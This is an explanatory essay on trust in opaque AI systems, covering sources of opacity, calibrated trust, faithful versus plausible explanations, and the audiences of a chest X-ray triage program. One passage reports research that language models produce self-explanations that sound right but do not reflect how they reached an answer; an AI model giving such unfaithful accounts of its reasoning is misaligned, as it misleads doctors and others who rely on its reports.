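# Who Needs to Trust Opaque AI Systems, and What Trust Each Audience Requires

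## Opacity, trust and explanation

An AI system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Most systems built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal values by working through examples, are opaque to nearly everyone who depends on them. Doctors, loan officers, patients and software engineers still have to decide how much to rely on these systems' output. Researchers in explainable AI try to help by explaining how a system works or why it gave a particular answer, often with the stated aim of increasing trust. The explanation needed depends on who is making the decision and what the decision is about.

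*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a public clinic in Singapore. In January 2025, the clinic began running all its chest X-rays through Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that sorts each film as normal or abnormal and displays a heat map over the image, next to a table of abnormalities. Abnormal films go to a radiologist the same day. When the program marks a film as normal, the clinic's doctor can look it over and send the patient home, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day.

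An engineer setting up this program has to decide where to put the cut-off between normal and abnormal. The default was 0.15. The team in Singapore lowered it to 0.10 so that the program would miss fewer sick patients, although it would also raise more false alarms. At that setting, it flagged 93.2% of abnormal films and passed 71.7% of normal ones. Those percentages don't settle the question for a radiologist reading a single film, who needs to know whether the patch coloured by the heat map over the left lung is pneumonia or an old scar. A patient going home with a clear result could do very little with the heat map, and wants to know whether the program could have missed something and who would notice if it had.

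### Where opacity comes from

In her 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of training, and complexity that even trained people cannot understand.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity, in which somebody has the information and does not share it. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) tested another commercial X-ray program, hChestXR, on 920 patients from a Turkish emergency department. The program scores each of eight findings from 1 to 100 and reports those that score above 50, a cut-off fixed by the manufacturer. Damar and Yaman had no access to scores of 50 or below, so they could not tell a 49 from a 2 or work out how the program would perform with a different cut-off.

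Some opacity comes from a reader's lack of technical training, so it varies from reader to reader. If the manufacturer of a medical AI system published all its code, most patients would understand the system no better, though a programmer might learn a good deal.

The third source affects programmers too. Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose a system's general architecture, its learning procedure and the data it learns from, but usually not the final values of its internal parameters. They can look up those values, but they cannot tell from them how the system turns an input into an output, because the parameters interact in ways that are almost impossible to trace. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) says that experts may have technical access to a system but still lack cognitive access to it.

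The distinction matters in practice because each source of opacity needs a different remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and teaching or a translation into ordinary terms helps people without training. Neither does much about complexity, so a company that responds to a complaint about complexity by publishing its code has not addressed the problem.

Whether a system is opaque depends on the person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of the elements that matter for understanding it. Zednik adds that different elements matter to different people. In a bank that uses software to score loan applicants, a teller needs to know what to enter in the income and address fields and which output to pass to the back office, while the engineer who maintains the software needs to know about the variables in between.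 In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues want researchers to ask who can interpret a system instead of whether it is interpretable.

*Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies opacity by who does not know the reasons for a decision and whether anyone could discover them. Opacity is "shallow" when a bank tells an applicant only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out the reasons. It is "standard" when the bank's own experts do not know the reasons either, and "deep" when they could not possibly know them. An applicant who meets shallow opacity has a grievance against the bank for not giving the reasons, but with deep opacity the grievance, if there is one, is that the bank used the system at all.

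### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to depend on a system for a stated purpose while exposed to harm if the system is wrong. A doctor who reads every film independently and ignores the program's output does not trust the program, even if the doctor admires it, because the doctor is not exposed to its errors. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on people and automated machinery, Lee and See (2004) prefer to define trust as an attitude. They worry that defining it as an intention or a behaviour confuses it with other influences on what people do, such as workload and self-confidence.

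On either definition, trust differs from reliance, which is acting on the system's output. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but don't have time to switch it on. Relying on a system without trusting it is at least as common in offices and hospitals, where procedure often determines whether people use the system. A doctor in the Singapore clinic who leaves the default workflow alone is relying on the program's sorting of films, whether or not the doctor trusts it. Usage logs are therefore good evidence of reliance but rather poor evidence of trust.

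Trustworthiness is a system's ability to do what a person depends on it to do. Trust is warranted, or calibrated, when it matches that ability, but people can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe excessive trust among pilots who did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and among the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned. They also describe paper mill operators who trusted automated controllers too little and lost much of the benefit by rejecting them. Following an AI system when it is wrong is now usually called over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is called under-reliance; researchers can count cases of both.

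Trust needs to match a system's reliability on each of its functions, not just on average. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that varies in this way. Measured against CT scans, the program hChestXR caught 90.8% of collapsed lungs but only 58.0% of cases of pulmonary oedema, which is fluid in the lungs. A doctor with a single level of trust in the whole program would trust it too much or too little on at least one of these conditions.

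### Trust as trust in a contract

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, include this dependence on a purpose in their definition of trust. They argue that all trust in an AI model is trust that it will keep some "contract", written or unwritten, and that a discussion of trust should specify which one. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The model is trustworthy for that contract if it can in fact keep it. A model may well make correct predictions, which is one possible contract, but fail to treat racial groups equally, which is another.

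The contract also covers the circumstances of use. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* concerns using the same Lunit program on children, although its developers trained it on 262,445 X-rays of adults. A good record with adults supports a contract about adults, but someone has to check separately whether it supports one about a four-year-old.

Trust that a model is correct can depend on knowing when it is correct, not just how often. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals a bias that makes it right more often for some kinds of cases than for others. Their example is a credit-scoring model that does better on certain groups of applicants. The model's accuracy has not changed, but a loan officer who knows this pattern can tell when the model is worth consulting.

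They also require that trust be caused by the model's trustworthiness, not just match it in level. Suppose someone trusts a model because its interface is polished. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so this trust may happen to be about right. But it is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. The definition suggests a test, which is to measure people's trust before and after deliberately making the model worse. If their trust doesn't change, it was based on something other than the model's trustworthiness.

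Jacovi and Miller distinguish two grounds for trust in an AI system. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning, and extrinsic trust from its observed behaviour. They compare this to trust in doctors. A patient may trust one doctor for citing respectable studies to support a recommendation, and another for a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school known for hard examinations.

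Intrinsic trust requires that a person understand how the system actually reasons, and that this reasoning fit what the person already believes good reasoning on the subject looks like. Many people cannot meet the second condition. A layperson may be able to follow every branch of a small decision tree for diagnosing lung disease without knowing whether the branches are sensible, and simplifying the system further will not help.

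Extrinsic trust is available to more people, but it depends on the quality of the evaluation. Someone who trusts a system because it passed a test is trusting that the test cases resemble the cases to come, that conditions have not changed since, and that the score measures what the person cares about. A person who cannot judge the evaluation can rely on an expert who has judged it, which Jacovi and Miller count as a form of extrinsic trust by proxy. This is probably the only option for the patient in Singapore. Trained people ask for extrinsic grounds too. One of the doctors whom Kuang and colleagues interviewed wanted to know the program's sensitivity, its specificity and the standard of comparison, as for any other medical investigation. It is disputed whether such grounds are enough without any explanation.

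Lee and See list three bases for trust in automation: performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). The first two correspond roughly to extrinsic and intrinsic trust. Purpose has no obvious place in the division into reasoning and behaviour, though a loan applicant might care about it more than anything else. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) follows work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in drawing a related distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether something is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. Wood's example is a drone built purely for attack. An army fighting another army may find it highly trustworthy, while a peacekeeping force may find it deeply untrustworthy because peacekeepers have a different job.

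The question "Do people trust it?" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out who trusts the system, for what purpose and on what grounds. "Emergency doctors trust hChestXR to catch collapsed lungs in adults, because of a comparison with CT scans" includes all three, so somebody could check the claim and act if it turned out false. Adding these details can also show that people trust something other than what was assumed. The Singapore doctors told Kuang and colleagues that it helped to know a radiologist would still read every film, so part of what they trusted was the clinic's arrangements.

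### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced an output or how it works in general. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish it from interpretation, their term for the understanding the person gains. An explanation does not guarantee that understanding. One doctor in Singapore found the heat map unhelpful for patients with several abnormalities, saying "the whole heat map lights up then I'm scratching my head".

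A few kinds of explanation recur in the research. The simplest is the confidence score, a number for the system's level of certainty. The Lunit program gives a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings, so an X-ray might get 85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 4 for a nodule. The score is an explanation only in a loose sense because it gives no reason, but designers offer it for the same purpose as other explanations. A score of 85 does not necessarily mean that the system is right 85% of the time.

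Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For a refused loan, it might give most of the weight to income and a little to the applicant's address. A saliency map presents such estimates as a heat map over an image, marking the regions said to have influenced the output. *FLPneXAINet*, a study of software for predicting pneumonia, applied two common techniques, LIME and Grad-CAM, to chest X-rays. LIME hides a few regions of the image at a time to build a simple approximation of the model for that one X-ray. Grad-CAM colours the areas that most affected the prediction.

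Explanation by similar past cases shows the person earlier examples that the system treats as close to the present one, such as three old chest X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis of pneumonia, without describing the system's inner workings. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also produce written step-by-step reasoning. A model asked about a cough might list the symptoms, rule out two causes and settle on a third in fluent prose.

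Any of these explanations may be local or global. A local explanation covers one output, such as a heat map on a particular patient's film, while a global explanation covers the system's overall behaviour, such as a ranking of the most influential variables across all cases. Giving people the wrong kind can easily disappoint them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. The managers and clinicians who receive it want information the list doesn't contain: why one variable outranks another, how the prediction would change if they intervened, and whether the data are sound.

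### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about AI that processes text, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, developers can train a separate component to imitate explanations that people wrote. Its explanations will read well, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

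An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to how the system reached its answer, so better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that "explains" its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights, by design, misrepresent what drove the answers.

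People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. But a heat map marks which parts of the input are supposed to have mattered, and researchers can test this by erasure. They blank out the regions marked as most important and check whether the output changes, then blank out the regions marked as unimportant and check whether it stays the same. The test assumes that each part of the input contributes independently, but a faint shadow on a lung, for example, may matter only in combination with the outline of the heart.

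Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever exist, since any explanation simple enough to use leaves something out. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. There is particular reason to ask this about the written reasoning of language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours self-explanations that sound right over accurate ones, and most evaluations have looked only at how they sound. A doctor who accepts such an explanation without checking it may give the wrong treatment.

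## Listing the audiences and what each must decide

Anyone choosing an explanation or a test for an opaque system first needs to list the people who depend on it and what each must decide. Regulators' lists are short. In 2024 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published principles on transparency with its Canadian and British counterparts. The FDA's *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* lists "health care providers, patients, payors, and others" as needing information. *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, from the British regulator, the MHRA, defines transparency as clear communication to "relevant audiences". Paterakis and colleagues divide users by their skill with AI into data scientists, data analysts and domain experts, which leaves no obvious place for patients.

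There are two more thorough ways to list the audiences. Tomsett and colleagues list people by their role in relation to the system. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes them by what they know and what they are trying to do.

### Six roles around one system

Tomsett and colleagues take one machine learning system at a time, including its training data, interface and documentation, and ask how each person or organisation relates to it. They define six roles:

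- Creators own, design, train, document, deploy or maintain the system.
- Operators give the system its inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions informed by those outputs.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom those decisions affect.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data the creators used for training.
- Examiners audit or investigate the system.

Every system has creators, operators and executors. It has data-subjects only if its creators used personal data, and examiners only while someone is inspecting it. One person can hold several roles. A driver who follows a route from a phone app is an operator, an executor and a decision-subject.

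For the chest X-ray program at the Singapore clinic, the six roles lead to a list like this:

| Role | Who holds it | What they must decide | What they can check | What an error costs them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | The program's developers, and the team that set the clinic's cut-off | Whether the program is ready, and how many false alarms to accept for fewer missed illnesses | Code, training data, error rates on films with a known diagnosis | Repairs, lost sales, liability |
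| Operators | Staff who send films to the program and open its results | Whether this film is one the program can handle | The patient's age, the quality of the film, the stated uses of the program | A repeated film, or a misleading result passed to a colleague |
| Executors | The clinic's doctor and the radiologist | Whether to send the patient home, treat or order more tests | The film itself, the symptoms, earlier films | A missed illness for which they must answer |
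| Decision-subjects | The patient | Whether to accept the result, ask for another opinion or come back | Their own symptoms, and whether a doctor has read the film | Untreated illness, or needless tests and worry |
| Data-subjects | The adults whose X-rays the developers used for training | Whether to object to that use | Very little, unless the developers disclose it | Loss of privacy |
| Examiners | Regulators, hospital auditors, investigators of a missed diagnosis | Whether to allow the program, or who was at fault | Test results, and records of past outputs if anyone kept them | Approving a harmful program, or blocking a useful one |

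Measuring a program's error rate is harder than it sounds. Creators usually compare the program's answers with labels attached to a collection of X-rays. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the labels in public collections such as ChestX-ray14 came from the text of radiology reports, and nobody verified them image by image. A good score therefore partly measures agreement with the reports, including their mistakes. To address this, the researchers repeated their main test on X-rays where a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung pixel by pixel.

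Examiners who compare groups of patients have a related problem, since a program may look worse for one group only because that group has a different mix of illnesses. The same researchers dealt with this by sampling the same combinations of findings and labels for every demographic group.

An examiner's needs also depend on when the examination takes place. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported that the FDA had cleared a program that helps doctors find lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities. A regulator making that decision is concerned with outputs the program has yet to produce, while someone investigating a missed tumour two years later is concerned with one past output. Tomsett and colleagues point out that this investigator needs a stored copy of the output and its explanation, or a program that can reproduce both exactly.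 That may be very costly if the program keeps learning in the meantime. A hospital that wants this option has to arrange for it in advance.

Data-subjects see outputs only if they also hold another role, so explanations of single outputs don't help them. They need to know what data the creators used and how it affects the system. Where they have a right to have data deleted, using it may achieve less than they expect. Deleting an X-ray changes a neural network's behaviour only if the developers retrain it, but immediately changes the behaviour of a system that compares each new case directly with stored ones.

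The table omits the people who bought the program. Tomsett and colleagues discuss a similar case in banking, where one employee tells a loan applicant the decision, but more senior staff decided how a score turns into an offer or a refusal. That makes the senior staff the executors. By the same reasoning, whoever at the clinic decided that a patient with a "normal" film could go home before the radiologist's report is also an executor. That person may never look at a film, so a heat map would be useless to them. They need to know how many sick patients the rule would send home in a year.

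### Doctor or patient as executor

Tomsett and colleagues could not agree on who the executor is when a doctor uses an AI system for advice, so they listed both the medical professionals and the patient. The doctor chooses treatment options with the system's help, and a body such as the UK's General Medical Council would hold the doctor responsible. But the patient decides whether to have the treatment. If the patient is a child, or an adult who cannot decide, a parent or legal representative may be the executor.

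The disagreement matters in practice because a decision-subject needs to know why someone else made a decision, while an executor needs help making one. Patients seem to want both. *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026) reports on seven discussion groups with 34 patients in Germany in 2022 and 2023. Karger asked them to imagine that an AI system had found signs of a serious disease in their scan and that their doctor doubted it. Only one participant said they would trust the AI diagnosis and follow the treatment, and only a minority trusted the doctor's judgement unreservedly. Most would seek a third opinion.

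These patients behaved like executors but had almost none of an executor's means of checking the AI system. They did not feel able to judge its quality. They wanted someone to tell them how accurate it was and what kinds of data its developers had used, and they treated the developer's reputation as a good sign of whether to trust the system. The groups were unusually well educated and comfortable with technology, so other patients may find such systems even harder to judge.

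Some patients are now also operators of a different system. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research showing that patients view nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does, and says that patients have begun asking AI models to help interpret the reports. A patient who pastes a report into a chatbot is still a decision-subject of the X-ray program, but is also an operator and executor of the chatbot. The clinic's list covers only the X-ray program, so the chatbot needs its own list.

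### Knowledge and goals

Suresh and colleagues think "executor" is too coarse a label. A doctor and a patient may both be executors, but they probably need different explanations because the doctor knows far more medicine. They also object that defining people by role tends to fix their needs in advance. Lists of roles usually assign debugging to creators, for example, although a nurse may be the first to notice that a program fails on patients in wheelchairs. People's needs also change as they get used to a system, even if their role stays the same.

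Sorting people from novice to expert does not solve the problem, since someone can be an expert in one thing and a novice in another. Suresh and colleagues instead distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and long education, instrumental knowledge from practice with tools, and personal knowledge from a person's own life. Each kind can concern machine learning, the data domain (medicine, in the case of an X-ray program) or the milieu, meaning the physical and social surroundings in which people use the system. The combinations make a grid of nine:

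| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of how a model learns | Familiarity with programming toolkits and ready-made models | Tricks of the trade, such as which settings tend to work |
| Data domain | Symptoms and treatments | Experience with medical devices | Memories of one's own illness or of similar cases |
| Milieu | Theories about society, such as how past housing policy affects lending | Everyday use of virtual assistants and recommendation systems | Values, attitudes and cultural knowledge |

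They describe needs separately, at three levels. At the top are two long-term goals: understanding the model and building trust in it. Below these are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving the model;
- checking that it complies with standards;
- working out how to act on its output;
- justifying an action to someone else;
- learning how it uses one's data;
- learning about the subject itself;
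- contesting a decision.

The bottom level has five tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or finding where the model is weak. A single task can serve several objectives. A doctor might look for signs of discrimination before deciding whether to use a program's advice, and a patient's lawyer might look for them when contesting the result.

Because knowledge and needs are separate, any person can have any objective, which makes it easier to see whom researchers have neglected. Suresh and colleagues classified 58 papers on explaining AI systems. Twenty-one dealt with debugging or improving a model and 21 with justifying decisions, with some papers in both groups. Only seven dealt with contesting a decision and six with learning how a system uses one's data.

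A few papers mentioned persuading the user as a need. Suresh and colleagues left it out because it is a need of the company deploying the system, not of the person receiving the explanation. A list of what audiences need for trust should probably leave it out too.

The grid is less useful for finding people, because it helps describe a patient or an auditor only after someone has thought of them. The six roles work better as a checklist, since one can ask who holds each role. Suresh and colleagues also admit that "milieu" and "personal knowledge" are broad categories that may need further division.

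### Where the methods give different answers

Suppose a radiologist who uses the X-ray program also writes machine learning software, but did not help develop this program. Under the role method, the radiologist is an executor and perhaps an operator. Tomsett and colleagues would explain individual outputs, and would also explain how the program works if the radiologist needed to know that to use it well. They would have no particular reason to offer the training films. Suresh and colleagues would record formal knowledge of medicine and instrumental knowledge of machine learning, and would ask whether the radiologist might want to look for faults in the program. If so, the films and the error rates would be worth sharing.

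Some faults call for this combination of knowledge. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes a collection of X-rays in which most films labelled as showing a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Patients with drains were already receiving treatment, so missing their collapsed lungs would have done much less harm. The model scored far lower on films without drains, where a correct answer mattered most, than it did overall.

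An engineer might see nothing odd in the tubes, while a doctor would recognize them but might never see the error rates. Someone has to know what a drain means and also think to test the films without one separately. Two people could do this together, but only if they talk to each other. Tomsett and colleagues allow medical experts to join the creators, so their method can accommodate a radiologist who has been asked to help, but it gives no reason to ask one.

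A patient with a long history of lung disease is another such case. In the role method, this patient is a decision-subject like any other. Suresh and colleagues would also note the patient's personal knowledge of the disease, and perhaps some formal knowledge, since patients often read about their own condition. This patient might recognise a patch the heat map has coloured as a scar that doctors investigated years ago, which the doctor would want to know before ordering another scan.

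Some evidence suggests that people in the same role view AI differently depending on how much they know about it. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 79.7% of surveyed patients who called themselves AI experts felt positive about health care facilities that use AI, compared with 46.2% of those who said they knew nothing about AI. However, the survey measured attitudes, and a person who likes the idea of AI may need just as much information as one who dislikes it.

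Knowledge doesn't explain all the differences either. Karger's patients had similar levels of education but disagreed about opaque systems. About half didn't mind the opacity as long as the system was proven to perform better. The rest wanted to be able to reconstruct how it reached a result, partly so that someone could clear up a misdiagnosis and assign responsibility. A clinic that treated patients as a single audience would disappoint one group or the other.

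### Testing the methods against a survey

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) compares what people in different positions want from generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It reports a survey of 400 people: 250 end-users, 94 builders who develop AI or put it into products, and 56 policymakers. When asked to pick the two things that mattered most to them when using these tools, all three groups put accuracy and the protection of personal data at the top.

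The groups differed in their lower-ranked priorities. Builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how a tool works, and policymakers were the most likely to want to know whether AI had produced something. But the priorities they shared fit better with the view of Suresh and colleagues that the same goal can occur in any group than with the expectation that each group has its own goals.

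The groups differed much more over which features they thought their AI tools provided. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, including cited sources, confidence scores, independent audits and a way to report errors. They also said whether the AI tool they had used last, or used regularly, provided each one. Smith and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available to get the gap. If a feature scored 80 for importance and 30% of people said they had it, the gap would be 50.

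| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average importance of the features | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average share saying a feature was available | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Average gap given in the text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Average gap given with the chart | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Knew of or had used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

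The article gives two slightly different sets of gaps without explanation, but the order of the groups is the same in both. Importance hardly varied, so nearly all of the difference came from availability. The largest gap for end-users was 55 points, for labels showing the system's confidence. On the same feature, the gap was 29 points for builders and 30 for policymakers.

Smith and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of power, since builders have the most influence over which features exist. They also mention the simpler possibility that builders know where to look for them. The survey recorded what people believed was available, and nobody checked the tools. For example, 80% of builders but only 66% of end-users said their tool provided information about privacy. The calculation leaves out the many people who could not answer, including 121 who did not know whether independent audits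 were available.

Knowing where to look seems to explain at least part of the gap. System cards, in which developers describe an AI system's tests, limits and risks, are public, but fewer than a third of end-users had heard of them. Policymakers, who don't build AI for a living, knew of them almost as often as builders did, so familiarity seems to come from working with the subject of AI, whether or not a person writes code. End-users who knew about the cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

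The sample is a reason for caution about all of these numbers. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and 110 through their own professional networks. Most policymakers came through the networks, and the article is inconsistent about whether most builders did. People who know AI researchers may well be better informed than others in their profession. About two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States or South Africa. The survey was also about chatbots and similar tools, so its percentages do not apply to patients with X-rays.

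### What changes with the task

Smith and colleagues also gave people specific situations and asked which three kinds of extra information would help most. All three groups first imagined asking a chatbot where the Magnetic North Pole is, and they most often chose sources, an explanation and a confidence score. When end-users then imagined asking about a headache that had lasted four hours, the share who wanted a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% to 44%.

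Some of that rise may be due to the wording. In the North Pole question, the statement said the system was for "educational study support" and not for final academic claims, which has little to do with the situation. In the headache question, it warned against using the system for diagnosis or treatment and advised seeing a medical professional. People may have chosen the headache statement partly because it was better advice, but the wording is unlikely to explain all of the 32-point rise.

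In the builders' scenario, they had to choose a model for a new product, and the share who picked at least one feature concerning oversight of the system, such as audits or information about training data, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers did not move towards oversight features. Their scenario, preparing a briefing on new rules for AI, sounds at least as serious, but their task was still to judge a chatbot's answer. The task seems to have mattered as well as the stakes.

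A smaller hospital study, *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026), found a similar effect in workshops in Geneva with health professionals, software developers, patients, students and others. Participants rated how much transparency they would require before accepting each of five uses of AI. The average rose from about 6.5 out of 10 for a public chatbot to more than 7.7 for a system that recommends treatment, with document summarising, triage and diagnosis in between. Participants considered triage the riskiest use, but they required more transparency for diagnosis and still more for treatment.

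Bjelogrlic and colleagues then briefed the participants for up to 20 minutes on methods for explaining AI and their limits. The average ratings for each use moved by only 0.1 to 0.25 points, but such a short briefing is a very weak test of whether formal knowledge of machine learning changes what people ask for. Each workshop had 20 to 29 volunteers, who stated their preferences without using a real system.

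These results fit the role method better than they first appear to. Smith and colleagues sorted people by occupation, whereas Tomsett and colleagues define a role by what someone does with a particular system. An AI engineer who asks a chatbot about the North Pole is an operator and an executor, just like a schoolteacher who asks the same question. The role method therefore predicts that they would want much the same information, and on the whole they did.

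Occupation predicted what people had heard of and what they thought was available, though the published results do not separate the effect of the job from the effect of the knowledge it brings. The task predicted much of the change in what they asked for. Each entry on the list should therefore pair a person with a decision. A doctor who also helps the clinic choose its software needs two entries, one for deciding whether a patient can go home and one for deciding whether the program is good enough to buy. A person's knowledge matters most when deciding how to present the information. How often the program misses collapsed lungs may be relevant to both the doctor and the patient, but the patient will probably need someone to explain what a collapsed lung is.

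## Measuring whether an audience's trust is deserved

Asking people how confident they feel does not show whether they are right to trust a system. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice raised people's confidence in their answers by an estimated 46 points on a 100-point scale, while the share of answers they got right fell by about 18 percentage points.

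Jacovi and Miller's test requires making a system worse on purpose to see whether trust falls, which a hospital can hardly do. But any imperfect system already gives both good and bad advice, so researchers can check whether people follow the good advice more often than the bad. To do this, they need to know what people did and whether the advice was right.

### Questionnaires, agreement and changed answers

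Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure trust. People rate statements such as "I am confident in the system", and researchers average the ratings. One widely used scale includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Someone who fully agrees with this about a system that errs one time in ten is mistaken, but the answer raises their trust score, so a higher score is not necessarily better.

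Researchers can also measure reliance by counting how often people's decisions match the AI system's advice, though some people would have made the same decision without it. To account for this, researchers can ask people to answer alone, show them the advice and let them answer again. The share of answers that change shows how much the advice influenced people, though some may have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

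*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often they changed their answers. Neither count depends on whether the advice was correct.

Questionnaires also predict behaviour rather weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less trust. One of them said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A hospital would probably want its doctors to check a system's claims in the same way.

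### A case where stated trust and behaviour diverged

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to a public collection of Python code. The language model GPT-4o had reviewed each change. Participants saw three changes with only the model's recommendation, three with the recommendation and its reasons, and three with both of these plus highlighted lines of code and a longer explanation. They filled in a trust questionnaire after each set.

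| What participants saw | Average trust (out of 5) | Decisions that matched the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Recommendation, reasons and highlighted code | 3.99 | 77.5% |

The fullest explanation had the highest trust score, but people followed the advice most often when they saw the reasons without the highlighting. The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak, because the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in trust or agreement after correction for multiple comparisons. An error in the task-assignment program also paired some code changes with some conditions more often than others.

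Every recommendation in this experiment matched what the project had actually decided, so every disagreement counted as an error. People rejected correct recommendations 22.5% of the time with the highlighting and 10.8% with reasons alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that the detailed explanations gave people more to object to, and that the extra disagreement may reflect better-informed decisions. The highlighting might help people catch bad recommendations, but the experiment couldn't test this because it included none.

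### The arithmetic of joint accuracy

Three probabilities determine how well a person and a system do together. Let *a* be the probability that the system is right. Let *r* be the probability that the person ends up right when the system is right, and *s* the probability that the person ends up right when the system is wrong. Then:

joint accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·s

With only two possible answers, the over-reliance rate (the share of wrong advice followed) is 1 − *s*, and the under-reliance rate (the share of right advice rejected) is 1 − *r*. With more possible answers, a person can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one, so researchers have to measure *s* directly.

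Suppose that a program sorts X-rays as normal or abnormal and is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reader uses it first without an explanation and then with one:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 90 | 85 | 88 |
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 89 | 89 |
| Under-reliance | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 90% |

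With the explanation, the reader accepts three more of the program's right answers but misses three more of its mistakes. Accuracy stays the same, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

The reader also does slightly worse than the program alone, correcting 4 of its wrong answers but rejecting 5 of its right ones. To beat the program, a reader has to correct more wrong answers than they reject right ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive a general limit from this. If a system is 90% accurate, nobody who follows less than 80% of its advice can beat it. Only 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, so someone who rejects more than 20 corrects at most 10 and rejects more than 10 right ones.

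### Weighting the errors by their cost

The tie at 89 depends on treating all mistakes as equally bad. With the explanation, the reader follows 9 wrong answers instead of 6 and rejects 2 right ones instead of 5.

Suppose the reader is a doctor who sends a sick patient home when she follows a wrong answer and orders an unnecessary scan when she rejects a right one. If sending the patient home does ten times as much harm as the scan, the total harm rises from 65 units without the explanation to 92 with it, so her patients are better off if the clinic leaves the explanation out.

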